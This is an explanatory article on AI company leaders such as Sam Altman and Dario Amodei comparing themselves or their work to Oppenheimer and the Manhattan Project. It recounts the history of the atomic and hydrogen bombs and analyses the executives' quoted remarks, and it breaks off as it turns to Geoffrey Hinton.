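# AI leaders who compare themselves to Oppenheimer and the Manhattan Project

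## What was the Manhattan Project, and who was Oppenheimer?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer (1904–1967), a theoretical physicist, directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs. Heads of AI companies and leading AI researchers have compared their work to his, quoted him, and proposed the Manhattan Project as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work a human can. Several companies say AGI is their goal.

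Four people come up most often. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who trained as a physicist, heads Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and still runs it. Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers.

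### Fission, Szilard and the letter to Roosevelt

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons (uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus) and found that the uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces. The products weighed less than the original uranium. The missing mass had turned into a great deal of energy, in line with Einstein's equation E = mc². Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled the Nazis to Sweden, did the calculations with her nephew Otto Frisch, who named the process fission.

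When a uranium nucleus splits, it also releases neutrons. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's official history, explains that these neutrons can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn. This chain reaction produces steady heat if it is controlled and an explosion if it is not.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of this five years earlier. According to the Department of Energy's short biography *Leo Szilard*, he was crossing a London street in September 1933, a few months after fleeing Hitler's Germany, when he realized that an element which released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed might sustain a chain reaction, and so might make a bomb. He wrongly suspected that beryllium was such an element, and he found little support. That year Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist in Britain, dismissed hopes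 of practical atomic energy as "moonshine".

In March 1939 Szilard, by then at Columbia University in New York, confirmed with a colleague that uranium gives off about two neutrons for each one it absorbs. He wanted physicists to keep such results secret. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist doing similar experiments in the same building, wanted to publish. The attempt at secrecy largely failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a French team that had made the same finding, refused to take part.

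Szilard then needed about $35,000 for uranium and graphite. Columbia was reluctant, and the army and navy both turned him down. So in July he and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian refugee, drove to Albert Einstein's summer house on Long Island to ask for help. Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, warning that uranium research made extremely powerful bombs conceivable and that Germany was probably working on them. Roosevelt heard its contents in October, some weeks after the war in Europe had begun, and appointed a committee. The first government funding for the research was $6,000.

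Fear of a German bomb drove all of this. The discovery had come out of Berlin, and the refugees had no doubt that Hitler would use such a weapon. They were wrong about how close he was to having one, though nobody in America could have been sure of that in 1939. German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start, Gosling writes, but an Allied intelligence mission did not establish how far away they were until 1944. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that he would "have never lifted a finger" had he known.

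### Groves, Oppenheimer and Los Alamos

For two years the American effort moved slowly. A British report sped it up in July 1941. The report concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, would produce an enormous explosion, and that a bomb could be ready in roughly two years. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the United States entered the war.

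According to Gosling, no single decision created the project. Roosevelt's approval of full-scale plants in December 1942 followed from commitments he had made in January, which in turn followed from tentative steps going back to 1939. It is hard to find a moment in this history when somebody weighed the whole danger and chose to go ahead.

In September 1942 the army gave command of the Manhattan Project to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had directed the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had obtained a production site in Tennessee. He ran the whole project, which cost about $2.2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them did not need to know what they were making, and many learned it from the radio after the bombing of Hiroshima.

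Oppenheimer had a narrower job. He had earned his doctorate at Göttingen in Germany and taught at Berkeley and Caltech, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists*. In the summer of 1942, he led a small group of theorists working out how much material a bomb would need. He argued for a single secret, isolated laboratory where the scientists could talk freely to one another. Groves took up the idea and chose Oppenheimer to run it. He seemed an odd choice because he had little administrative experience, left-wing sympathies, and no Nobel Prize, which several of his future subordinates had. But he proved very good at the job. He spent the first months of 1943 crossing the country to recruit. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, remembered that nobody else in the laboratory came close to Oppenheimer in knowledge, and that he made each person feel their work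 mattered.

Szilard and Edward Teller also matter to the later arguments. Szilard went to the project's laboratory in Chicago, where Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Szilard waited until most people had left, then shook Fermi's hand and said it would go down as a black day in human history. He objected to the army's rules against scientists discussing their work, and Groves distrusted him so much that he drafted a letter proposing to intern him for the rest of the war. Teller, also a Hungarian refugee, went to Los Alamos but was more interested in a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer let him work on it while the rest of the laboratory built the atomic bomb.

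### Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, before any bomb was ready, but the work continued. Groves and the army's chief of staff had already acknowledged in August 1944 that Japan would probably be the target.

Some of the Chicago scientists objected. In June Szilard and six others signed the Franck Report, which called for first demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land and warned that a surprise attack on a Japanese city would set off an arms race. In July Szilard circulated a petition to the president. Oppenheimer disagreed with them. He sat with Fermi and two other physicists on a panel that advised the government on the bomb's use, and the panel concluded that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender.

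The first test, which Oppenheimer had named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert at 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945. The bomb used plutonium, an artificial element made in the project's reactors in Washington State, and exploded with the force of about 18,600 tons of TNT. Oppenheimer said afterwards that it had reminded him of the legend of Prometheus, whom Zeus punished for giving fire to humanity, and of Alfred Nobel's vain hope that dynamite would end war. American bombers dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan surrendered on 14 August.

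Nobody knows exactly how many people the two bombs killed. The historian Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, found that published figures cluster around two totals. American military estimates from the 1940s put the dead at about 110,000, including 70,000 at Hiroshima. Japanese and international scientists made new estimates in the 1970s that included groups such as Korean forced labourers and commuters, and arrived at about 210,000. Wellerstein sees no defensible reason to average the two totals, and recommends that writers say whose estimate they are using.

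### The hydrogen bomb and the 1954 hearing

After the war, Oppenheimer was the main author of a plan to put atomic energy under international control. It became the basis of an American proposal at the United Nations. The proposal failed because the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before any control system came into force, and the United States wanted the controls first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

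That revived the argument over Teller's weapon. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb uses the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse light ones. Its fuel is cheap and designers can keep adding more, so its explosive power has no natural upper limit. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had replaced the Manhattan Project, asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

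The General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, and all eight members present agreed. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally because it "might become a weapon of genocide". Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi called it an evil thing in any light, but wanted the renunciation to depend on the Soviet response. To the objection that the Russians might build one anyway, the six replied that an American programme would not deter them and that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

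Technical doubts played a part, since nobody yet had a workable design, but the committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. In the same report, it recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use, so its members had not turned against nuclear weapons in general.

President Harry Truman overruled them. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he announced that he had directed the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. The first full test, in November 1952, released more than 500 times the energy of Trinity.

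In the spring of 1954 the commission held a four-week hearing on whether Oppenheimer could still be trusted with secrets. It covered his old Communist associations and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *Edward Teller* records that Teller testified against him. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance and with it his role in government. The phrase "technically sweet" comes from his testimony at the hearing, and describes a technical solution so attractive that people pursue it before asking what to do with it.

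### The man, his words and the project

An AI leader who invokes this history may be referring to Oppenheimer himself, his words, or the Manhattan Project as a way of organising work, and each has different implications.

AI leaders who compare themselves to Oppenheimer claim a similar role or responsibility, but the comparison leaves open which period of his life they mean. In 1945, as director of Los Alamos, he built the bomb and advised against a demonstration. In 1949, as a committee chairman, he tried and failed to stop the hydrogen bomb, and by 1954 he was an outcast. The comparison may also fit poorly because the chief executive of an AI lab (a company or division that builds the most capable AI models) raises the money, approves the buildings and decides what to release. Groves did much of that work on the Manhattan Project, and the president decided to use the bomb.

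A person can quote Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet", or the line from the Bhagavad Gita about becoming Death that he later said he had remembered at Trinity, without knowing what he was referring to. The quotation is therefore weak evidence of the person's motive until one checks how they used it.

People who propose a "Manhattan Project for AI" are mostly talking about management. They want to gather the best people, give them government money and a deadline, and perhaps keep the work secret. Large American science programmes used the Manhattan Project as an organisational model for decades after the war. Someone can recommend that model for AI without seeing themselves as the new Oppenheimer.

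An AI leader may compare himself or his work to Oppenheimer or the Manhattan Project (a self-comparison), or a journalist, biographer or critic may make the comparison about him (an attributed comparison). Only a self-comparison is direct evidence of how the leader sees himself, and even then he may be performing for an audience.

In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Michael Nielsen (2023) likens people who build AI while deeply worried about it to participants in the Manhattan Project. Nielsen has worked on AI and, in the late 1990s, at Los Alamos, though not on weapons. He was speaking before a private screening of the film *Oppenheimer* to an audience that included many AI workers. He had recently met a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent. Asked why they worked there, the person mentioned having a nice house and car in the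 meantime. This anonymous remark was made at a party and may have been half joking, but it suggests that some people's motives are ordinary and personal.

Nielsen also warns against assuming that later justifications for the project motivated its participants in the 1940s. Defenders now cite nuclear deterrence, the lives saved by shortening the war, or the bomb's inevitability, but he thinks these reasons played little or no part in most participants' early thinking. The same caution applies when AI leaders explain, years later, why they started their companies.

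An AI leader who compares himself to Oppenheimer may be admitting that he knowingly accepts a grave risk. Or he may be showing a significance motive, the wish to matter, in this case by taking part in something of historic importance. Both can be true, since a person can see a danger clearly and still want to be the one who handles it.

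## Which AI leaders have made the comparison, and what exactly did they say?

Altman and Amodei have both compared themselves or their work to the atomic bomb and its makers. Altman did so over dinner with a reporter in 2019 and again on a comedian's podcast in 2025. Amodei did so in a filmed interview in 2026, choosing Szilard when asked about Oppenheimer. The most prominent comparison for Hassabis comes from his biographer.

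Almost all of these remarks came up in conversation rather than in prepared statements. Most people know them from a headline, so it helps to know who was asking, who was listening and exactly what the speaker said.

### Altman's dinner with a reporter, 2019

In the summer of 2019, Altman had dinner with Cade Metz, a New York Times technology reporter, a few days after Microsoft pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. AI researchers knew OpenAI well, but few others had heard of it, since ChatGPT was more than three years away.

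Metz published his account of the evening on 31 March 2023, and Fox Business (2023) quoted the main passage in *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare*. Altman compared his company to the Manhattan Project, calling the wartime effort a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to". Metz wrote that Altman said this as if he were chatting about the next day's weather.

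Altman also mentioned that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday, 22 April, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman compared the scale of OpenAI with the Manhattan Project* (2023). He paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible.

The first remark is about size. Taken literally, it was far from true in 2019. The Manhattan Project's budget would be tens of billions of dollars today, while OpenAI had Microsoft's pledge and a tiny fraction of the wartime workforce. But Altman was talking about what OpenAI aspired to, and the bomb gave him a way of telling a reporter how big he meant the company to become. (As Metz quotes him, he measures the Manhattan Project against OpenAI and not the other way round. That is probably just an accident of speech.)

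Sam Altman could have chosen a gentler example of an enormous project, such as the Apollo programme. He seems to have had the bomb in mind for some time, since he floated a "Manhattan Project for AI" in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, months before they helped found OpenAI.

The shared birthday is harder to interpret. It has no bearing on scale or danger. Someone who knows he shares a birthday with Oppenheimer and mentions it to a journalist has presumably thought about the likeness in personal terms, but people also bring up such coincidences as small talk over dinner.

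Business Insider reports that Altman also asked that evening, "Am I doing something good? Or really bad?" The question suggests he had in mind what the project produced as well as its grandeur, but the sentence usually quoted leaves out this doubt.

That sentence alarmed Jennet Conant, who has written a book about Los Alamos. She wrote in Alta, a California magazine, that she found the account as terrifying as anything in Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, and she described Altman as boasting while he calmly contemplated a radically altered future. Much of what frightened her is the calm, a detail that comes from Metz, as do the wine and the weather. Without these details, the quotation reads like an ordinary founder talking about his ambitions, though the project he admires is alarming.

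The timing of Metz's article also made a 2019 remark about a small, ambitious company seem to describe the OpenAI of 2023. The article came out just after OpenAI released GPT-4, in the same week that more than a thousand people, including Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful. Fox Business covered the letter and the dinner in one story.

Metz's article also quoted Kelly Sims, an investor who had worked with Altman as an adviser at OpenAI, who said, "In a single conversation, he is both sides of the debate club." If that is right, no single remark of his reliably shows what he believes. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Fox Business and Business Insider asked about the comparison.

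### Altman, Musk and the film, 2023

Nolan's *Oppenheimer* opened on 21 July 2023. Altman wrote on Twitter that he had hoped it would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that "it really missed the mark on that" (NDTV, *Open AI CEO Feels 'Oppenheimer' Failed To Inspire Children To Be Physicists*). Musk agreed. Singh (2023) reports in *Oppenheimer fails to impress ChatGPT maker Sam Altman and Twitter-owner Elon Musk* that the most inspiring film Altman had ever seen was *Apollo 11*.

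Neither man compared himself to anybody here, but the tweet suggests what Altman wanted from Oppenheimer's story. The film dwells on the scientists' moral dilemma, and Altman judged it by whether it would draw young people into science. He seems to have thought that the making of the bomb could have been told as an inspiring story. He may have missed the point of the film, or he may have been expressing a reasonable wish, as someone who likes physics, for more physicists. We can't tell which from a short tweet, and we can infer even less from Musk's agreement about how Musk sees his own work on AI.

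Two months later, Altman told New York magazine that he had a lot of sympathy for the view that "something like OpenAI is supposed to be a government project". Fortune (2023) reported the remark alongside his call in the Senate for regulation. He did not mention the bomb, but the remark fits what he had told Metz. If OpenAI aspires to the scale of the Manhattan Project, it is natural to ask why a private company is doing the work, when the army ran the original and the president was responsible for it.

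### Altman on Theo Von's podcast, 2025

Altman later spoke to a much larger audience on *This Past Weekend*, the comedian Theo Von's popular podcast. Von recorded the episode, *#599* (2025), at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and it came out on 23 July 2025.

The conversation was friendly and often silly. The two had last seen each other at the presidential inauguration, where Von's chair had collapsed under him. Von said he had half expected OpenAI's office to have a drawbridge. Altman talked about his four-month-old son and said GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release, would be great. He expected an AI to be able to do his job as chief executive before long, which he thought was "awesome".

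Altman made the comparison with the bomb during a discussion of risk, after Von brought up Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who did early work on neural networks and now warns about where they may lead. Altman said that scientists have occasionally looked at what they made and asked themselves, "what have we done?" According to Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project*, he was thinking of the scientists who watched the first nuclear test in 1945, and was saying that people who work on AI sometimes feel the same way.

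When he made the comparison at dinner with Metz in 2019, he was talking about the size of the Manhattan Project. On Von's podcast, he compared AI researchers' reactions to what they had made with those of the project's scientists. He was speaking about the researchers as a group and did not compare himself to Oppenheimer, although he runs the company where they work.

Altman softened the comparison almost at once. He said that AI would probably be great, that there were "clearly real risks", and that nobody could predict the future. He then offered "a less dramatic example than the atomic bomb", the transistor, an electronic switch that physicists invented a couple of years after the war and that every computer now depends on. The transistor changed nearly everything without raising the same doubts about whether it should have been built. Altman did not say whether he thought AI was closer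 to the bomb or the transistor.

Benzinga wrote in its headline that Altman was "not joking about the risks". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*, wrote that Von's interview with Altman felt at times like staring into the void, and that Altman agreed with almost all of Von's doubts.

*On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. When Von asked Altman what he feared about AI, Altman first told a story about GPT-5 doing something he could not do himself, then mentioned what heavy use might do to people's mental health. The writer thinks the second worry is fair but complains that Altman left out the gravest possibilities, such as people losing control of AI systems or dying out because of them. In this reading, the "real risks" in the bomb passage mostly meant lost jobs and a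 lost sense of purpose.

The critic has a good point. Altman invoked Trinity, an explosion that everyone can picture, without connecting it to any particular thing that AI might do. He could have done so, since he had written in a February 2023 blog post that AGI would bring a "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Perhaps he thought a comedy podcast was the wrong place for the details, or did not want to frighten customers just before a product launch, but we can't tell from the interview.

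His position is clearer from two other things he told Von than from the bomb passage. He described a race between companies, Lichtenberg reports, and argued that if OpenAI did not move quickly, somebody else would, and the technology might slip away from the people who cared most about its effects on society. This is the counterfactual argument, that taking part is right because someone less careful would otherwise do the work. The refugee physicists of 1939 reasoned much the same way about Germany.

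He also said that ambition and competition can blind well-meaning people and lead them to do things that are bad for society. "By the way, I include us in this," he added. He made that admission without mentioning Oppenheimer, and it is franker than anything in the passage about the bomb.

### Rhodes's book at Anthropic

Much of the interest in the bomb at Anthropic centres on one book, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a Pulitzer Prize-winning history that covers both the physics and the politics. In *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* (2026), Cory Weinberg, a journalist at The Information, calls the book essential reading for Anthropic's employees and says that Amodei counts it among his favourites.

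The firmest evidence is that Anthropic's employee book club ordered 100 copies of Rhodes's book. Rhodes travelled to San Francisco in late 2025 to speak to the club, though he has never met Amodei. A hundred copies is not many for a company of Anthropic's size, but few companies have a book club that reads a 900-page book on nuclear weapons and then invites the author.

Rhodes told them that the AI boom gave him a sense of déjà vu, because people fear that every new technology will destroy the world. When the English started burning coal in the seventeenth century, preachers called it the devil's excrement. Cars also set off protests. He thinks a society gradually surrounds a new technology with "social, legal, moral, cultural controls" until people can live with it. He is now writing a comic novel in which robots take over the world and turn out to be stupid.

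This argument is surprising from Rhodes, the leading popular historian of the bomb, because the bomb is a poor example of it. The American plan for international control of atomic energy failed, and within a few years both superpowers were building hydrogen bombs. Coal and cars are easier cases, since neither could destroy a city in a morning. But nobody has dropped an atomic bomb on a city since 1945, and Rhodes could fairly say that some controls have held so far. Weinberg thinks Anthropic's people may turn out to be right, and points to recent cyberattacks by AI agents.

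Interest in the book goes beyond Anthropic. In May 2023 Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has a large following among people who work on AI, interviewed Rhodes for more than two and a half hours. Patel's notes to the episode, *Richard Rhodes*, describe both AI development and the Manhattan Project as efforts to develop a powerful, unprecedented and possibly apocalyptic technology in an arms race whose state nobody could be sure of. The notes don't compare who ran the two projects or why.

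Reading Rhodes doesn't show that engineers compare themselves to the bomb's makers, since they might read him for the physics or because colleagues are reading him. But there are signs that the comparison affected how Amodei worked. Weinberg reports that Amodei wrote some early OpenAI memos on computers with no internet connection, so that nobody could hack them, and that he worried about being kidnapped in China by people who wanted AI research secrets. Those are the worries of somebody who thinks he is handling something like a weapons secret, and he had them well before Anthropic existed or had anything to sell.

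### Amodei on Szilard and Oppenheimer, 2026

Bloomberg released Emily Chang's film *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* on 10 June 2026. Chang interviewed Amodei and his sister Daniela, who founded Anthropic with five others.

Near the end, Chang asked Amodei why anyone should trust him, given how much he stood to gain. He answered that it was rational for anyone who knew nothing about him or the company to start with distrust. She then brought up *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which he confirmed was one of his favourite books, and asked whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer.

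According to a transcript of the film *Inside Anthropic* (2026), he replied, "The figure I most identified with was Leo Szilard," whom he described as the first to have the idea of a chain reaction. He did not think the world would get through this with larger-than-life personalities, or with "figures who try to be at the center of everything". He added, "I actually see Oppenheimer as a failure case, as what should not happen." He said that many powerful actors have interests in AI, and that it will only end well for everyone if there are checks and balances everywhere.

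Amodei did not raise the comparison himself, and he changed it rather than accepting or refusing it. His use of the past tense also suggests that he may have been describing his experience of reading Rhodes. Rhodes opens the book with Szilard at a London street corner, long before Oppenheimer becomes important, and plenty of readers with no connection to AI must have taken to Szilard. Identifying with a character in a book is milder than claiming to be his successor.

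Amodei picked out one fact about Szilard, that he saw the possibility first, and Amodei has a similar story about himself. At OpenAI he worked on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, and he says in the film that few people believed it at the time. He also likes to describe the growth of AI as a smooth exponential, in which nothing seems to happen for a long time and then everything happens at once. A chain reaction grows the same way. He may have recognised himself in a physicist who saw where such growth would lead before his colleagues did, though he did not draw that connection for Chang.

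Weinberg explains the affinity differently, describing Szilard as the man who conceived of the chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control. That is fair as far as it goes, but it leaves out his part in the 1939 letter to Roosevelt. Szilard is an uncomfortable model for Amodei as well as a flattering one, because he helped to start the project and could not steer it by the time of his 1945 petition.

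Amodei's position also differs from that of Szilard, who never ran the Manhattan Project or any large part of it. Amodei heads one of the most valuable companies in the world, and Chang told him in the same film that he was at the centre of the AI universe. In terms of what he controls, he is much closer to Groves, or to Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, than to Szilard.

Amodei's phrase "failure case" is ambiguous. Oppenheimer succeeded at the job the army gave him, but later failed when he tried to stop the hydrogen bomb and lost his security clearance. Amodei's next words suggest a different kind of failure, in which too much depends on a single commanding person. That concern is about how power should be arranged, and it would apply even if the person were wise and kind. He may also have been criticizing rivals, but he named nobody.

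His own remedy gives a fairly large role to people like himself. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a longer cut that Bloomberg released a week later, he said that the trustworthy companies should get together and put the untrustworthy ones in a position where they have to adopt the same standards. He named Hassabis, whom he has known for 15 years, as someone he trusts. Having a few executives who trust one another in charge is better than having one man in charge, but most people would not call it checks and balances. In the June film, he also called for outside checks, saying the government should require AI models to be tested and audited before release.

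He made that request after another, less noticed comparison with the bomb. Chang asked why the government would let a private company control such a powerful technology. Amodei replied that earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear weapons, the internet and GPS, had come from government or at least started there. AI, he said, was the first that the private sector had built without a serious government role. He called this "a dangerous and unstable situation" and said that he would not have chosen it. He did not want the government to take over the companies, because he was frightened of either governments or companies having the technology.

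This comes close to what Altman told New York magazine in 2023. Both men run private companies, and both have said there is something odd about a private company doing this work. Amodei goes further by saying what worries him about it. He contrasts AI with the bomb because, with AI, nobody with public authority was in charge from the start.

Weapons came up again in the film when Amodei said that some outside companies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model had told him things like "This is a super weapon. Please don't release this." Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public at the time because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The quote is Amodei's recollection of what the companies said, and he had an interest in repeating it because it makes the model sound formidable and Anthropic sound careful. But he was talking about something the model could do, which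 Altman had not done with Von.

In the longer cut, Amodei also looks to history for advice on how to behave. Asked how the pressure felt, he said that he had looked at people in the past who dealt with very high-pressure situations, and had learned to stay calm and keep each danger in proportion, as a surgeon or a military officer has to. Chang's question about Oppenheimer came late in that interview too, shortly before they discussed Amodei's estimate of the chance that civilisation collapses.

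### Comparisons made by journalists and biographers

New York magazine titled its September 2023 profile of Altman *The Oppenheimer of Our Age*. Those it quoted in his favour included Jack Kornfield, a Buddhist teacher who had meditated with Altman and called him "very much a servant leader". The two had discussed how to build compassion for all beings into AI. The profile asked how safe the public should feel when one fairly young man appeared to control how AI would enter the world.

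That question is about responsibility, and the magazine chose to use Oppenheimer's name in it. Altman had given journalists plenty of encouragement, since his remarks to Metz about the birthday and the scale of the project had been public for six months. But the heading isn't evidence that he thinks of himself as the Oppenheimer of our age.

Attributing the comparison to Hassabis requires even more care. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of him uses Oppenheimer as its frame. Oppenheimer led a great project and then had to live with it, which makes him an attractive frame for a book about the head of a large AI laboratory. The choice reflects what Mallaby thinks is at stake in Hassabis's career. Giving a biographer many interviews does not mean that a subject accepts the biographer's comparison. Only Hassabis's own words could show whether he sees the likeness, and which part of Oppenheimer's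 life he has in mind.

Journalists' comparisons can also shape what the leaders say next. Chang asked Amodei about Oppenheimer because she had heard about his favourite book, and his answer gave Weinberg a reason to visit Rhodes. After enough of these exchanges, an AI executive can expect the question and have an answer ready. What Altman said at dinner in 2019 is unusually valuable evidence because heads of AI companies were not yet routinely asked about the comparison, although he knew he was talking to a reporter.

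The table lists the statements by date. It leaves out Hinton, who has quoted Oppenheimer on scientific work without claiming a similar role.

| Speaker and setting | Date | Borrowed from the history | Self-made or attributed | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, at dinner with Metz | 2019 (published 2023) | Size of the Manhattan Project; Oppenheimer's birthday | Self-made | Scale |
| Altman, on Twitter | July 2023 | The film *Oppenheimer* | Neither; a comment on the film | Inspiring young physicists |
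| New York magazine, about Altman | September 2023 | Oppenheimer's name | Attributed | Responsibility |
| Altman, on Von's podcast | July 2025 | The scientists' reaction at Trinity | Self-made, about AI researchers in general | Responsibility, with the danger left vague |
| Mallaby, about Hassabis | 2026 | Oppenheimer's life as a frame | Attributed | Responsibility |
| Amodei, to Chang | June 2026 | Szilard as a model, Oppenheimer as a warning | Self-made, in answer to a question | Responsibility, and who should hold power |
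| Amodei, to Chang | June 2026 | The government origin of nuclear weapons | Self-made, about AI as a technology | Danger of private control without public oversight |

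## What did Oppenheimer mean by "technically sweet", and how do AI researchers use it?

Oppenheimer used "technically sweet" to explain why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb, which his committee had once advised the United States not to build. He said it on 13 April 1954, the second day of the hearing that ended his government career.

*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edited transcript, shows that Oppenheimer was answering friendly questions from his own lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, at that point. Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer, did not cross-examine him about the hydrogen bomb until three days later. But the commission had already alleged that he fought the weapon in 1949 and slowed it down, and Robb would soon hint that he did so out of sympathy for the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer had to explain both his opposition in 1949 and his support two years later.

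Oppenheimer began by saying that it was not very meaningful to speculate about what the committee would have advised in 1949 if it had known what physicists learned later. But he went on to say that when people come across something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it, and put off the argument over its use until the technical work has succeeded. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, which he thought nobody had opposed making. He could not imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known then what it knew by early 1951. He added that some of the members would agree with him and some would not.

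### The bad design of 1949 and the good one of 1951

The General Advisory Committee had been asked about a crash programme, which Oppenheimer explained to Robb as building the plants, buying the equipment and committing the country to the weapon "irrespective of further study". The design at the time, known as the Super, would use deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as fuel and would probably also need tritium, a rarer form that reactors would have to make. The committee saw no way to find out whether a model worked except to build it and set it off, perhaps many times. A successful one would devastate hundreds of square miles, but the committee could not tell whether it would do so more cheaply than ordinary atomic bombs.

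Eight days before the committee met, Oppenheimer had written to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member. He was not sure that "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could get it to a target "except by ox cart". But he also wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, because "we have always known it had to be done". He worried that congressmen and soldiers had seized on it as the answer to the Soviet atomic bomb. So even in 1949 he thought that somebody had to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, though he objected to promising to build one.

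Oppenheimer gave the hearing two answers about how much the technical doubts had mattered. He told Garrison that the committee had not based its advice on lack of feasibility, saying "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". Three days later he told Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing board, that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing" that arguably made little technical sense, and that it was therefore possible to argue that you did not want it even if you could have it. These answers don't quite fit together. My best guess is that the moral objection was sincere but much easier to press while the design was poor.

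By 1951 the Super looked even worse. Gordon Dean, who chaired the commission by then, testified that Ulam's studies at Los Alamos suggested the Super would not work, or would use up more atomic bombs than the country could spare. In June Dean brought the leading weapon designers together at Princeton, with Oppenheimer presiding. Teller arrived with a new approach. In outline, the Teller-Ulam design uses radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate store of fusion fuel before igniting it. Readers could not learn this from the transcript that the government published in 1954, which had cuts. The government has since released the whole text, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*.

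Dean said that after two days at the blackboard, everyone in the room was convinced and Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled". Dean was testifying on Oppenheimer's behalf and had reason to stress Oppenheimer's enthusiasm. But he also recalled that within four days he had committed the commission to a new plant with no money in the budget for it, which people don't usually do unless they are enthusiastic about an idea.

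Oppenheimer used "sweet" to mean that the new design was elegant, unlike the tortured old one. He told Gray that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the weapon. He told Robb that he had always thought the bomb a dreadful weapon, even if it was "a sweet and lovely and beautiful job" technically.

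### Does the sentence justify what it describes?

Oppenheimer's remark is only partly right about how scientists behave. The 1949 committee thought a determined effort would probably succeed, but still advised against making it. Oppenheimer could reply that the design was not yet technically sweet. But he expected some of his former colleagues to disagree with him about how a better design would have affected their advice, so he can't have thought the attraction was irresistible.

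The fact that people tend to build first and argue later isn't a reason to do it, but Oppenheimer came close to giving one on 16 April. He told Gray that once he saw how to make the bomb, it was clear "that one had to at least make the thing".

Oppenheimer's testimony to Garrison contains a better reason for "had to" than sweetness. He said that if the committee had had the technical insight he later gained, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should have recommended going ahead at full steam. If American physicists could find a workable design, Soviet physicists could too. That is a serious argument, but it doesn't depend on elegance, because an ugly design that worked would have raised the same fear.

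Arguing after the technical success also helps only if the argument can still change something. Gray asked Oppenheimer when his moral convictions about the hydrogen bomb had become strong, and Oppenheimer answered that it was when he realized "we would tend to use any weapon we had". Gray then asked whether he sharply distinguished developing a weapon from committing to use it. Oppenheimer thought there was a sharp distinction, "but in fact we have not made it". Someone who believes that has a strong reason to argue before the technical success.

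Oppenheimer also argued that his job had changed from running a laboratory to advising the government. He told Robb that as director of Los Alamos he would have done anything he was asked, including making the bombs in a different shape, if he had thought it feasible. The head of an AI lab can't divide the work that way, because he runs the laboratory and also decides what it will make and sell.

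### Hinton at the Royal Society

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote at an AI meeting at the Royal Society in London. The audience included Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who feared that people would learn to build a superintelligent machine before they learned to control one. Raffi Khatchadourian, who was writing a profile of Bostrom, overheard the two men talking afterwards and reported the conversation in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

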